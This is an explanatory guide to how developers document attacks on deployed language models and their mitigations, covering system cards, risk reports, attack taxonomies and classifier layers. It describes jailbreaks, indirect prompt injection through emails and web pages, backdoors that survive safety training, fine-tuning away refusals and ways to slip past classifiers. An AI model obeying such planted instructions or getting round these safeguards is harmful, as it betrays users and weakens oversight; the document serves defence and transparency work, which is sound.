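# Documenting Attacks and Mitigations for Deployed Language Models

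## What is safety documentation for a language model, and who uses it?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer then trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions, and refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Some people write prompts that get the model to answer anyway, or plant instructions in a web page or an email for the model to read. Safety documentation is any document in which a developer records such attacks and the model's other known risks, the measures against them, and the results of testing those measures. Some of these documents are public, and others go to a regulator.

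### Four ways to deploy a model

Deploying a model means making it available for people to use. In a chat product such as ChatGPT or claude.ai, the developer controls nearly everything except what the user types, including the choice of model, the system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), and any filters used with the model. With a programming interface, or API, another company's software sends text to the model and gets text back, and that company writes its own system prompt or uses none. An agent is a model with tools that let it open web pages, read mail, run code or click buttons, often for many steps before a person checks what it has done. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware.

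In a chat window, the attacker is usually the user and can only send text. Fakier notes in *System Cards Go Hard* that API customers could also make it look as if the model had already begun its reply, which sometimes got harmful behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. An agent reads text from strangers, so the attacker need not be the user. Anthropic counts every web page, embedded document and advertisement as a possible way to attack a browser agent, and an attacker who succeeds can use the agent to fill in forms or download files. An attacker who downloads a model's weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing, and can leave out any filter that the developer would have run alongside it.

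A model's measured safety can vary with the product it runs in, so a safety claim needs to specify the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model, reports that it gave harmless answers to 96.89% of test requests hinting at an eating disorder through the bare API and 99.67% on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. That is roughly one bad answer in 32 through the API and one in 300 on claude.ai. Anthropic saw a similar improvement on claude.ai with Mythos 5.1 in September. The gap can be far larger with agents. VentureBeat highlighted results for attacks using planted instructions from the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1%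 with extra protections switched on.

### Attacks and mitigations

An attack vector is a way to make a model, or the system around it, behave against the intentions of its developer or user. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that attackers can construct input that produces the results they want. A model receives its system prompt, the user's question and the contents of a web page as one sequence of text, and nothing in that text reliably identifies which parts are instructions.

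A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a detective novel. The model refuses when a user asks who the murderer is, but names the murderer when the user asks it to play a librarian briefing a colleague. The librarian role-play would be a universal jailbreak if it also worked for most of the other requests the developer meant the model to refuse.

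Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model processes. In a direct injection, the user plants them. For example, a translation app tells the model to translate whatever a customer types into French, but a customer who types a request for a limerick about cheese gets a limerick. In an indirect injection, the instructions arrive through a web page, a file or a tool. The owner of a recipe site might hide a line telling any AI model to praise the site's lasagne, and an agent asked for a shopping list then includes that praise in its response. In a more harmful example from Anthropic, an email that an agent is asked to summarise contains hidden text ordering it to send out all recent internal communications. The user is the victim of an indirect injection and may not notice it. The attacker doesn't have to choose a target, since one planted text on a public page can affect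 any agent that reads it.

A mitigation, which developers often call a "safeguard", is any measure that makes an attack less likely to succeed or less harmful. Developers usually use several together. For its Astra model, OpenAI lists training that makes the model refuse, classifiers around the model, and offline detection that helps staff disrupt abuse. A classifier is a separate AI model that inspects inputs or outputs and blocks or flags those it judges harmful. A harmless request that it blocks is a false positive. To protect agents, Anthropic inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, and in some products adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions the model attempts, so an attack has to get past both.

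Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* describes how the company brought in more than 50 experts, in fields from chemistry to law, to test early versions of GPT-4 before its release. OpenAI then added mitigations, and testing continued in further rounds.

### From a two-page card to a regulator's file

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model. They were worried about unfairness, because commercial face recognition had made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other people, and this came out only after release. They wanted each record to report the model's performance for each group of people and state which uses it is and isn't intended for. They gave two examples, a smile detector and a detector of toxic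 comments. None of their nine suggested headings covers deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave.

Meta thought that documenting a single model was too narrow, and in February 2022 it published a prototype "System Card" for the software that ranks posts in the Instagram feed. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) pointed out that the same image classifier may help to flag harmful content in one system and to recommend posts in another. A card for the classifier alone explains neither system. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) set out the plan to show a system's components, how they interact and what data they use. Meta already saw that disclosing too much of this information could help attackers.

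OpenAI soon used the name for something closer to a safety report. It opened a preview of its image generator in April 2022, according to its *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), and Fakier says the card for that system may have been the first. The GPT-4 card of March 2023 extended the format to language models. In it, OpenAI compared an early version of the model with the launched version, mentioned jailbreaks by name, and admitted that its mitigations were limited and in some cases brittle. A card for the model alone can miss a lot about the product built on it. The NTIA, a US government agency, noticed in this period that Google had published a model card for PaLM 2 but nothing for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it.

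The cards have since grown much longer, and the one for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to 212 pages. Developers now also add to them after release. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card dated 29 October 2026. Developers still don't use one standard name for these documents, and some call them model cards.

A system card covers one release, but some risks extend beyond a single release. Anthropic tried out a second document, the risk report, in 2025, and published the first one under its current safety policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed all of the company's models together, including those it runs only internally, and examined its mitigations and security as well. The next report covered a failure that had no natural place in a system card, because it lay in a company process rather than in any one model. Anthropic disclosed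 in August 2026 that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on its contractors' chats for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Regulators became users of safety documentation with the EU's Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers may also show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, signatories give the EU AI Office a Model Report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable. The Office receives the full text. If signatories also publish a version, they may remove anything that would weaken a mitigation or expose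 commercial secrets.

| Document | Purpose | Written by | Seen by | Issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, as Mitchell and colleagues proposed it | Help people judge whether a trained model suits a use | Developer | Public | With the model |
| System card | Describe a release: capabilities, safety tests, mitigations | Developer | Public | At release, sometimes with later addenda |
| Risk report | Argue that the risk from all the developer's models is acceptable | Developer | Public, with cuts; chosen reviewers may see more | Every three to six months at Anthropic |
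| Model Report | Justify to the regulator that a model's risks are acceptable | Signatory of the EU Code | EU AI Office; the public may get a summary | By market launch; for the most capable models, updates normally at least every six months |

### The readers and their decisions

A company that builds on a model has to decide whether the model suits a particular job and what protection to add. Benchmark tables are rarely enough to decide this. In *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) asked whether WildGuard, a system from the Allen Institute for AI, could replace the human moderators of English-language social media in South Africa, and they could not tell from its published safety scores. More specific figures can help a great deal. OpenAI's November 2026 card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse reports that it caught about 61.3%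 of such images tagged "Black", against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), who highlight this result in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that organisations need such figures to decide where to set the detection threshold and when to bring in human reviewers.

Users make smaller, more frequent decisions, such as whether to give an agent access to a mailbox and with which settings. The Opus 5 card helps less with these decisions than it appears to. In a test of browser use through Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, planted attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts against the unprotected model with extended thinking on, and in none with the strongest protections, which Anthropic calls auto mode. But Cowork never runs unprotected, and people who leave auto mode off still get one layer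 of protection. Anthropic left that configuration out of the comparison, so those people have no figure for their own risk, which probably lies between the two reported.

A security researcher who has made a model misbehave must decide whether the behaviour is worth reporting. This is harder than in ordinary software, where a vulnerability is fairly well defined. McGregor and colleagues point out that a model that correctly refuses 99% of the prompts that would produce toxic text will still, at scale, produce billions of toxic outputs, too many to report individually. They prefer the term "flaw", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. Under that definition, a model whose card states no intent or scope can't have flaws, however badly it behaves, so they want the card to list the uses its developer supports.

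Regulators decide whether to accept a developer's account, ask for more information or step in. Legislators also ask developers for information. After security incidents involving Anthropic's models in 2026, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote to the company about its finding of three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. The office asked for details without which that count is hard to interpret: which period, models and types of evaluation the runs covered, and whether Anthropic can affirm that there were no other incidents.

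An auditor has to judge whether the developer's conclusion follows from the evidence, and the public text may not be enough for that. The evaluation group METR reviewed part of the February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For that review, METR had five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic also asked METR to comment on whether the cuts to that report were appropriate.

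### What the documentation has to record

A company using a language model cannot choose its own protections without knowing which attacks the developer has found and which mitigations are already in place. Security researchers need the same information to tell new flaws from known ones. Users, regulators and auditors need measurements to judge whether the mitigations work. Documentation therefore has to record attacks, mitigations and measured performance, and identify the model version, product, date and tester for every figure.

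The version matters because neighbouring models can differ widely. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, so a company running GPT-5.6 Sol would greatly overestimate its refusal rate if it relied on Astra's figure. Mitchell and colleagues had already asked for the version number so that readers could match known bugs to the right release.

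The "product" being documented has to include the mitigations that were switched on. In one comparison of indirect prompt injection, Anthropic tested its own models without extra protections but tested other companies' models through their public endpoints, which may have had some. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the models.

Safety documentation needs to date the tests as well as the model. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that some scores for older models differ from those in earlier cards because it has since updated the evaluations. A reader who compares scores across cards may therefore mistake a change in the evaluations for progress in the models.

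Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to name the developer partly so that readers could spot conflicts of interest. This matters for Opus 5 because Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. Outside testers have biases too. OpenAI acknowledged that its GPT-4 red teamers typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its choice of testers had probably influenced how they probed the model and which risks they took seriously.

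## How should documentation classify and describe attacks?

Attacks with the same name can be very different. The term "prompt injection" covers both a customer getting a translation app to write a limerick and a stranger who never logs in getting a company's email agent to reveal internal messages. If a developer reports a single success rate for both, a company choosing a model can't tell which attack still works.

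### Five ways to sort an attack

Documentation can sort attacks by the attacker's goal, the entry point, the access the attacker needs, the stage of the model's life, and the number of exchanges. These are mostly independent, so a full description of an attack covers all five.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes four goals for attacks on generative AI. An attacker may want to make the system unusable for other people (availability), make it produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should (integrity), access private information (privacy), or get help that the system's owner has restricted (misuse, which includes jailbreaks).

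An attack's entry point may be the chat window, an uploaded file, a web page, the output of a tool, the training data or the model's weights.

Access is what the attacker must control beforehand. NIST lists four kinds: the ability to query the model, the ability to edit something it will read, control of part of the training data, and control of the model's weights. Access overlaps with the entry point, since nobody can alter weights without having them, but the two can differ. Some attacks transfer from one model to another, so an attacker can develop one on a downloaded model, with full access to its weights, and then type it into the chat window of a closed model. An entry that lists only "chat access" for such an attack omits how the attacker prepared it.

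The stage matters most for attacks on training. An attacker who slips text into the training data may create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both later training by other companies and extra safety training. Such an attack may therefore happen long before it does harm, and an entry should give both dates if the developer knows them.

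An attack can take a single message or spread over a conversation in which each message looks harmless. A filter that examines messages one at a time may well miss the second kind. If an agent has long-term memory, an attack can also extend across sessions. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from the security company Invicti, notes that an instruction that ends up in an agent's memory affects every later session that reads from it.

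### What a flat list hides

Suppose a company documents an email assistant and reports tests for jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage and denial of service. All four have a tick, and the list looks complete. But the testers looked for data leakage only by typing questions into the chat window, and they tested prompt injection only by planting text in emails to spoil the summaries. A grid of goal against entry point shows the same work differently:

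| Attacker's goal | Chat window | Incoming email | Attached file | Tool output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get restricted help (misuse) | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Obtain private data (privacy) | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Distort answers or actions (integrity) | Not tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Make the assistant unusable (availability) | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

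The testers covered four of the sixteen cells. Nobody has checked whether an incoming email can make the assistant send private data to a stranger, which is the most obvious way to steal it and an example that Vassilev and colleagues give. The company doesn't have to test all twelve remaining cells. For instance, a stranger has little to gain from using someone else's inbox to get restricted help. But with the grid, the company has to decide whether to test each one, and readers can disagree with its decisions.

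NIST's taxonomy has a similar structure. Its diagram of attacks on generative AI shows each goal with the kinds of access an attacker can use to achieve it. Its index lists prompt injection under all four goals and indirect prompt injection under every goal except misuse.

### What NIST, MITRE and OWASP built their taxonomies for

NIST published the report by Vassilev and colleagues to give later standards and practice guides a common vocabulary. Each entry on a class of attack explains how the attack works, which techniques researchers have demonstrated, which mitigations exist and where those fall short. The entries cite research papers throughout and are the best of the three for understanding an attack. They are also the slowest to change. The March 2025 edition is still current, and when NIST posted a notice in June 2025 of an error on page x, where the index of attacks begins, it left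 the correction to a future revision.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, built ATLAS for defenders who need to follow an attack from start to finish. It copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, and a technique is a method of achieving it. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 of the 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, and the two that MITRE added for AI are getting access to the model and preparing an attack on it. ATLAS includes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own red team attacked a model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled wrongly, and used those to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. A list of attack classes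 would record the model theft and the evasion separately, without showing that the theft made the evasion possible.

An ATLAS technique has an ID, a definition, one or more tactics, mitigations, and a label for the strength of the evidence. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026), which is part of MITRE, applied the catalogue to recent incidents involving the open-source agent OpenClaw. It mapped the attack patterns to ATLAS techniques and looked for the steps that attackers depend on, which are good places to put a mitigation.

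The OWASP (2026) Top 10 for LLM Applications describes ten risks, with attack scenarios and mitigations for each. OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of web security flaws, wrote the list for people who build applications on language models and need to know which risks to address first. The August 2026 edition was the first to check practitioners' opinions against incident data. Invicti reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

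Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would have missed the top ten if ranked on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if victims seldom noticed the attacks or nobody filed them as vulnerabilities. "No known incidents" in a developer's attack entry is ambiguous for the same reasons, so the developer should at least say where it looked.

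### Where they disagree about the same attack

| What happens | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a model out of refusing | Jailbreak | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
| Someone retrains a downloaded model until it stops refusing | Fine-tuning circumvention | Jailbreak | Data and model poisoning is the nearest entry |
| Text on a web page takes over an agent | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection |
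| A model gives a convincing wrong answer, with no attacker | Out of scope | Out of scope | Misinformation |

The word "jailbreak" causes the most confusion because its published definitions differ. In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues define it as an attack through prompts by the system's main user. MITRE's ATLAS definition includes changing a model's weights or safety mechanisms, and it also appears in *LLM Jailbreak*, a page of MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defences. Under NIST's definition, a developer could truthfully report that nobody had jailbroken its open-weight model, even if people had retrained it to stop refusing.

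NIST has also had difficulty separating jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison (2024), a software developer who follows these attacks closely, complained that an earlier edition wrongly treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition partly separates them by making jailbreaks and direct prompt injections two kinds of "direct prompting attack", but its index still labels the whole group "Prompt Injection". OWASP's definition is broader still. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives it as any input, from an attacker or a legitimate user, that changes the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, a description that fits nearly every jailbreak.

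The OWASP list also mixes different kinds of entries. Prompt injection is an attack, sensitive information disclosure (number two) is a consequence, and excessive agency (number three) is a design weakness in which the application gives the model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. The stolen mailbox would belong under all three, because a planted instruction made an assistant with too much freedom give away private data. This overlap is harmless in a list of priorities, but a developer who counts attacks by OWASP category will either count some of them three times or choose a category arbitrarily.

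A developer can avoid much of this confusion by giving a taxonomy ID and its edition alongside a plain description. "LLM07" meant system prompt leakage in OWASP's 2025 list and means misinformation in the 2026 one. ATLAS changes faster. It had 66 techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), and about 101 in the May 2026 release, by CyberDefenders' count. MITRE now issues a new release every month, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). NIST gives prompt injection the same ID whatever the attacker's goal, but gives model poisoning three IDs, depending on the heading.

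An attack's ATLAS tactic is a less reliable label than its technique. PromptRiskDB's copy of the catalogue lists prompt injection under "Execution", while a summary hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists it under "Initial Access". Microsoft's red team has recorded it under "Defense Evasion". The classification may have changed between releases, and an attacker can also use an injection at more than one stage.

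### Microsoft's description scheme

Microsoft's red team describes its findings in a way that keeps attack, weakness and consequence apart. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, set out five parts:

- **System**: the model or application under test, from end to end.
- **Actor**: the person whose behaviour the testers imitate.
- **Tactics and techniques**: the stages of the attack and the methods at each stage, with ATT&CK or ATLAS IDs where they exist. A further item, the procedure, holds the steps needed to reproduce the attack.
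- **Weakness**: whatever in the system makes the attack possible.
- **Impact**: the harm that follows.

One of their examples is an assistant that summarises email. The actor is a scammer, who sends a message containing a hidden instruction to show the user a malicious link. The technique is indirect prompt injection. The weakness is the model's trouble telling instructions from data, and the impact depends on the link, which might install malware or steal data. This attack would again fall under several entries in the OWASP list, but here it is one record. Because the procedure is recorded separately, a developer can remove it from the public version and keep everything else.

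Bullwinkel and colleagues don't assume that the actor intends harm. In one test, the actor was an average user of an image generator. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the genders by hand. The weakness was bias in the model, and the impact was content that could reinforce stereotypes. In another test, the actor was a chatbot user in distress, who might mention a bereavement or thoughts of self-harm.

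NIST's taxonomy covers neither case because it leaves out failures that happen without an attacker. Safety documentation needs to include them. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that if a model produces the same harmful content for an ordinary user and for someone working hard to get it, the ordinary user's case is probably worse. Their argument is convincing because a jailbreaker expects the harmful content.

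The scheme also covers flaws unrelated to the model, which a document limited to attacks on the model would miss. For example, a video-processing application used an outdated software component that could let an attacker reach the service's internal resources with a specially made file. The operators updated the component and isolated it from the network.

Attack vocabulary doesn't always suit accidents. Microsoft's record of the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" among its tactics, although a person in despair isn't evading anything. Leaving the tactic blank would be better when there is no attacker. The scheme is also a format for test findings, so it has no fields for the affected versions, the current status or the date. Public documentation needs all three, because people will read it long after the test.

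### The fields of an attack entry

An entry that a company, a researcher and a regulator can all use needs seven fields. The example continues with the invented email assistant, after its developer has tested the missing cell:

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Goal, entry point and technique, with a taxonomy ID and edition | Private data through incoming email; indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015, March 2025) |
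| Affected versions and products | Every version and product tested, including those that resisted | Versions 2.1 and 2.2 on the web; the phone app cannot send mail and is unaffected |
| Precondition | The access the attacker needs, and any settings that must be on | The attacker can email the user, and automatic sending is on |
| Consequence | The worst result observed, and who suffers it | The assistant forwarded private messages; the victim is the mailbox's owner |
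| How it was found | Internal test, outside report or real attack | Internal red teaming; no cases in six months of server logs |
| Status | Open, partly mitigated or mitigated, and by what | Partly mitigated: the assistant asks before writing to a new address |
| Date | When the developer found it and last tested it | Found 3 March, retested 20 April |

The precondition is often the most useful field for a company. If an attack requires automatic sending and the firm has turned that off company-wide, its security team can skip the rest of the entry. The field also makes vague entries easier to spot, because "an attacker could extract data" is true of almost any system if the attacker already has the administrator's password.

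Developers should describe the consequence in words even if they also give a severity score, because the damage depends on what the model is connected to. OWASP's entry on hidden context (the system prompt and other material that users don't see) shows how much the damage can vary. Invicti says the severity of a leak ranges from informational to critical, with critical leaks helping an attacker run code or take large amounts of data.

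ATLAS has a scale that developers can use to record how an attack came to light. The lowest level, "feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The next two levels are "demonstrated" and "realized". PromptRiskDB's copy lists prompt injection as "realized" but jailbreaks only as "demonstrated". The jailbreak rating looks too low, given that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe hand-written jailbreaks circulating widely on online forums. Developers who use the scale should therefore add their own evidence and not just copy MITRE's label.

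"Fixed" is seldom the right status for an attack on a model. Updating the video application's component removed a known flaw, but training a model to resist planted instructions only makes the attack less likely to succeed. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input can produce any output. A developer who writes "mitigated" and gives the date of the last test claims no more than they know. MITRE ATLAS also records two dates. For example, its July 2026 data file lists one tactic as created in January 2022 and modified in April 2025.

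### How general a description should be

OWASP has one entry for prompt injection, the research group FAR.AI works with a list of 67 attack techniques, and the security company CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods* names more than 185. One entry is too few for a developer's documentation because it can't record that an assistant resists planted text in emails but not in images, which Invicti considers a mostly undefended route, along with audio and video. With 185 entries, a reader would struggle to see which are variations on the same weakness, and a small change to an attack would seem to require a new entry.

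A reasonable rule is to give two attacks separate entries only when their preconditions, consequences or necessary mitigations differ. Two role-plays with different wording need only one entry if they exploit the same weakness and the same mitigation stops both. Attack text in an email and attack text in an image need separate entries if the classifier can read only the email.

Documentation is more useful when it describes why an attack works as well as what it looks like. Vassilev and colleagues group hand-made jailbreaks by two causes. Some exploit a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others phrase a request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training never covered. A developer who reads the second description knows to extend the safety training, but an attacker learns very little from it. NIST points out that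 the techniques for getting around restrictions are often the same whatever the restriction is meant to prevent, so an entry can usually leave out the harmful subject too. How much more to cut from a public entry depends on what an attacker could do with it.

### Recording what nobody tested

A blank cell in the email assistant's grid could mean that the attack failed, that nobody tried it, or that it couldn't apply to this product. Documentation should use a different word for each. Entries marked "tested" should also include whether the attack worked and, if it failed, how hard the testers tried. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do.

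Microsoft's test of its multilingual Phi-3.5 models is a good example of stating clearly what a test covered. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the red team tested the models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. Safety training after the initial training had been in English only, yet refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. They add that languages with less training text need further investigation. Someone planning to offer the model in Yoruba can therefore see that this result doesn't cover it.

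Documentation that marks an attack "not applicable" should say why. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a small model may not understand a request written in an unusual encoding, in which case testing it with encoded attacks would probably waste effort. A larger successor may understand the same encoding easily. If the developer copies "not applicable" from the old model's card to the new one, the new card will rule out an attack that could now work.

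## What should documentation say about each mitigation?

The attack entry for the invented email assistant describes its mitigation only as asking the user before writing to a new address. A company that wants to switch on automatic sending also needs to know whether an administrator can turn the question off, whether it covers calendar invitations as well as emails, and how often people click "yes" without reading. Most products have several mitigations, and documentation has to include this kind of information for each one.

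### The layers a request meets

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, has published a report on its members' mitigations and their known weaknesses. Its account of the weaknesses is probably the more reliable part, since developers have little reason to exaggerate them.

The first mitigation is access rules, which determine who may use a model and which version they get. They can keep a dangerous capability away from unapproved users entirely. Developers may also give a version with weaker mitigations to approved users, such as vaccine researchers who need to discuss pathogens. Access rules fail when a banned user opens a second account, or when an attacker gets in through an approved user with poor security. Documentation should explain who can get a weaker version, how the developer checks their identity, and which version the published test results cover.

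An input classifier then checks the request. It may be an ordinary language model prompted to judge whether the text is harmful, a model trained for the job, or a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the main model's internal calculations as input. Probes are fast, take little compute, and can sometimes detect a problem when the text looks harmless. But developers generally have to retrain them for each new model version, so a probe's results on the old model shouldn't go into the new model's card. Attackers can get past a prompted classifier by spreading a harmful project over several messages or accounts, so readers need to know whether a classifier checks one message, the whole conversation or the account's history. They also need to know whether it blocks a request, ends the session or alerts a human reviewer.

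If the request gets through, the model may refuse it. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples and by rewarding answers that people or other AI models prefer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this training changes a model's behaviour without removing its capabilities, and that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Jailbreaks can also bypass it. Too much of this training makes the model decline ordinary medical questions.

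Some developers also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data. A prompt can't extract what the model never learned, but a user can paste the missing material into the conversation, and a model may work out a dangerous method from harmless sources. Documentation should therefore state whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or was trained to refuse to share it. If customers can train the model further, the documentation should also describe how the developer checks the customers' training data and the resulting model.

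Agents need limits on their tools as well. A developer can run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach, require a person's approval before it runs code, or limit how long it works alone. These limits still help after an attacker has fooled the model. They are much less useful if a customer gives an agent full control of a mailbox when it only needs to read the mail, or if a user approves every request. Documentation should list the default permissions and which of them a customer or user can change.

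An output classifier checks what the model has produced, so it can catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* card describes a monitor that checks everything going into the image generator, then the finished picture before the user sees it. Text is harder to screen because chat products usually display an answer as the model writes it. A classifier can stop the answer partway, but the user may already have read the important part. The entry should specify whether users can see any output before the check finishes.

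Later monitoring searches stored conversations for patterns that live classifiers missed. It can connect requests made weeks apart, though often only after the harm is done. Human reviewers are better at judging ambiguous cases, but they are slow and have to read private conversations. The Forum's report notes that detailed monitoring may not suit customers who handle classified or sensitive information. Documentation should say which customers are exempt and how long the developer keeps logs.

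Documentation should also describe what happens to an account after a violation. OpenAI has described this for people who look for child sexual abuse material in ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the user gets a warning, loses the flagged conversation and can't use ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

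### Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers

In July 2026, when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after a suspension, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. Attackers and defenders ask for much of the same help. Someone who scans a company's code for flaws may want to repair them or to break in. Anthropic therefore sorts requests into four categories:

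| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding an intrusion | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test it), writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
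| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

Some prohibited requests have legitimate uses. Anthropic acknowledges, for example, that defenders regularly use techniques for evading security software, but it blocks them because they could do great harm and often appear in real attacks. In the high-risk category, whether a request is legitimate depends on who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier can't establish either from the request alone, so Anthropic blocks the whole category for now. The weakness is in the access rules rather than the classifier, so a customer who read only about the classifier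 might not understand why it is so strict.

Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for blocking harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks. If it blocks everything above 80, it might catch 90 of every 100 harmful requests and wrongly block 10 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 60 might catch 98 of every 100 harmful requests but block 60 of every 1,000 harmless ones. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, accepting more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks.

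Anthropic also lists what these classifiers don't cover. Fraud, cheating in games and stealing from cryptocurrency wallets are out of scope, although separate classifiers block some of these. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count as a failure either, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. Researchers can use the list to avoid reporting behaviour Anthropic never meant to prevent.

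The boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests can move even if Fable 5 stays the same. When another company releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, finding flaws of that kind becomes a low-risk use. Anthropic also warns that it may change the classifiers in response to feedback, so the list needs a date. The list describes what Anthropic intends, which may differ from what the classifiers do. A security firm choosing a model would want the "large fraction" of blocked low-risk requests as a percentage, preferably for its own kind of work.

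### A classifier with its own model card

Most classifiers get a paragraph or two in the card of the model they protect, but OpenAI (2026) published a separate card for its classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. The card covers the classifier's training data, definitions, evaluation, intended uses and known limitations, and describes how OpenAI chose the version it launched.

A separate card makes sense because other organisations also run this classifier, which OpenAI offers free to those it approves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that these organisations must be able to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US non-profit. The classifier also does only part of the detection, because it looks for new images, which have no digital fingerprint on file.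 Rodriguez and colleagues describe how platforms pair such models with hash matching, which compares uploads with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already verified.

OpenAI reports both an offline evaluation and an online one. The National Center gave it restricted access to data from past cases for training and evaluation. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 200 showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to 38%, which fits OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Human reviewers would see far fewer harmless images, but children whose images the old tool missed would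 gain little.

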